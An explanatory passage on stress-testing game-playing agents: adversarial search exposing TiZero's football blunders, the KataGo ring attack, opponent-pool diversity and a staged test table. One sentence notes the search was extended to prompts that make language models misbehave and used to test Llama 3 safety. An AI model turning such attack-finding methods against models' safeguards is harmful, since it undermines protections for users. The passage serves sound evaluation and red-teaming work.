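TiZero did better than the reference policies on average when play started from random situations. In about 90% of the situations MADRID's search found, however, weaker policies outperformed it. Reference policies scored against it about 70% of the time within 128 steps, compared with 3,000 steps in a full match. In the videos, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal and failed to tackle an opponent who was walking with the ball.

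MADRID can find only mistakes that at least one reference policy avoids. Since 48 of the 51 reference policies came from TiZero's own training, MADRID could easily miss a flaw common to that whole run. The built-in bots helped because they regularly passed to better-placed teammates, which TiZero rarely did. The search averages only four games per situation and keeps the most extreme results, so some of the gaps are probably due to luck. Replaying the stored situations many more times would show which gaps are real.

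It also matters whether an opponent can create the situation during play. MADRID can put players anywhere on the pitch, so some of its arrangements may never arise in a match. The ring attack on KataGo was serious because an opponent could build the ring starting from an empty board.

The first author's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), extends this kind of search to prompts that make language models misbehave. Meta used the method to test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

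### How varied is a pool?

A pool with many members can still contain few that play differently. Comparing their moves is a better check than comparing their network weights, because two networks with different weights may play identically. One of the *Alpha-Kitten* recipes built its agents from six sub-networks, each of which had first copied a different teacher. After league training, the two sub-networks that the agent used to choose a move still agreed in 83% of positions.

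A tester can instead compare results and treat two opponents as different if they beat different agents. Nash averaging in effect does this, but it misses differences that no agent in the pool exposes.

Opponents by different authors are usually a safer choice, although they may also share habits. Lanctot and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of 30 rock-paper-scissors bots, most of them written by different people. In games between bots it had never seen, the network was right 56% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Even opponents held out of training may therefore be partly familiar to an agent.

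### A practical order of tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources, since an agent that fails one of them isn't ready for those that take more. The exact order varies between games.

| Test | What a good result makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, with seats alternating | Set-up faults that favour one side | How strong the agent is |
| Random and simple scripted players | An agent that never learned the basics or has forgotten them | Play against competent opponents |
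| Saved versions from the same run | Forgetting, or cycling through old strategies | Flaws common to the whole run |
| Agents from other seeds | Reliance on one run's quirks or conventions | Flaws of the training method |
| Held-out agents from other developers, and people | Failure against the kinds of play in that pool | Rare situations and deliberate attacks |
| A search for difficult situations | Large mistakes that the reference policies avoid | Mistakes that they all make |
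| Several exploiters with a stated budget | Weaknesses that this much effort would find | Weaknesses that need more effort or a different approach |
| An outside team that adapts its attacks | Weaknesses that the developer's own methods overlook | What a better-equipped attacker would find |

If a game is small enough for evaluators to compute an exact best response to the agent, they can use that instead of the exploiters. This is the only test that rules out every weakness against a single opponent.

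Held-out opponents become less useful with repeated testing, because a developer who keeps adjusting an agent until it beats them is in effect training against them. An evaluation should therefore keep some opponents unused until the final test.
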